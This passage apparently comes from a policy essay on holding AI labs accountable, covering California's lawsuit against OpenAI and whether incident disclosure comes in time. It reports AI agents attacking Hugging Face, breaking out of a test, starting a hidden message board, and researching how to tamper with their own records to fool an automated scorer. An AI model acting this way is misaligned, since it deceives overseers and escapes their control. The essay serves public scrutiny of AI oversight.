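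The financial penalties might be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. But the court could count violations in other ways, and could also make OpenAI give up profits. The state also wants a court order forcing the company to change its practices. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, though a judge may keep trade secrets and dangerous details out of the public record.

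Another lawsuit has already produced evidence of this kind. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The group Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. His testimony was useful evidence that someone inside OpenAI sometimes objects, but the group still lacked details of when and why the committee had intervened, because lawyers ask witnesses what will help them win the case.

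These proceedings concern deception, nuisance and poor control of agents, not whether a model reached a capability threshold. Investigators may still come across records of such a determination, for example by asking what OpenAI's staff knew about the research model's abilities when they resumed testing on 7 July.

### Whether secrecy fails in time to matter

These events can seem reassuring. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack three days after it ended, and learned who was responsible five days after that. The victim had its own records, which OpenAI couldn't edit. One disclosure also led to others, as OpenAI reviewed its old test runs, officials asked for documents, and the message board that agents had started in May became known. A company that expects to be exposed has a reason to disclose an incident first. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better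 to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

On a less reassuring view, almost all of this followed from one large, clumsy attack. Without it, OpenAI might not have searched its records for the Medicare breach, which the Australian agency didn't know about until OpenAI emailed. The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and reported, so it probably understates the typical delay. Agents may also become harder to catch. Many of those in the Hugging Face attack were researching how to tamper with their own records, although the aim was to deceive an automated scorer, not their human overseers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a "major warning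 shot" that "might be the last one we get".

I think the second view is much closer to the truth for capability thresholds. A threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards before a model does harm, so evidence that arrives with the harm is too late. It can still help in assessing the next model, as evidence from the July attack may have helped OpenAI assess Astra a few weeks later.

Cybersecurity is also the easiest case, because a model that breaks out of a test leaves traces on other people's computers. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen leaves no such traces until someone uses it to make one. An attorney general could demand the records of a company's determination about biological capability before then, but would need a reason to suspect that the determination was wrong, and would probably have to get that reason from an employee.
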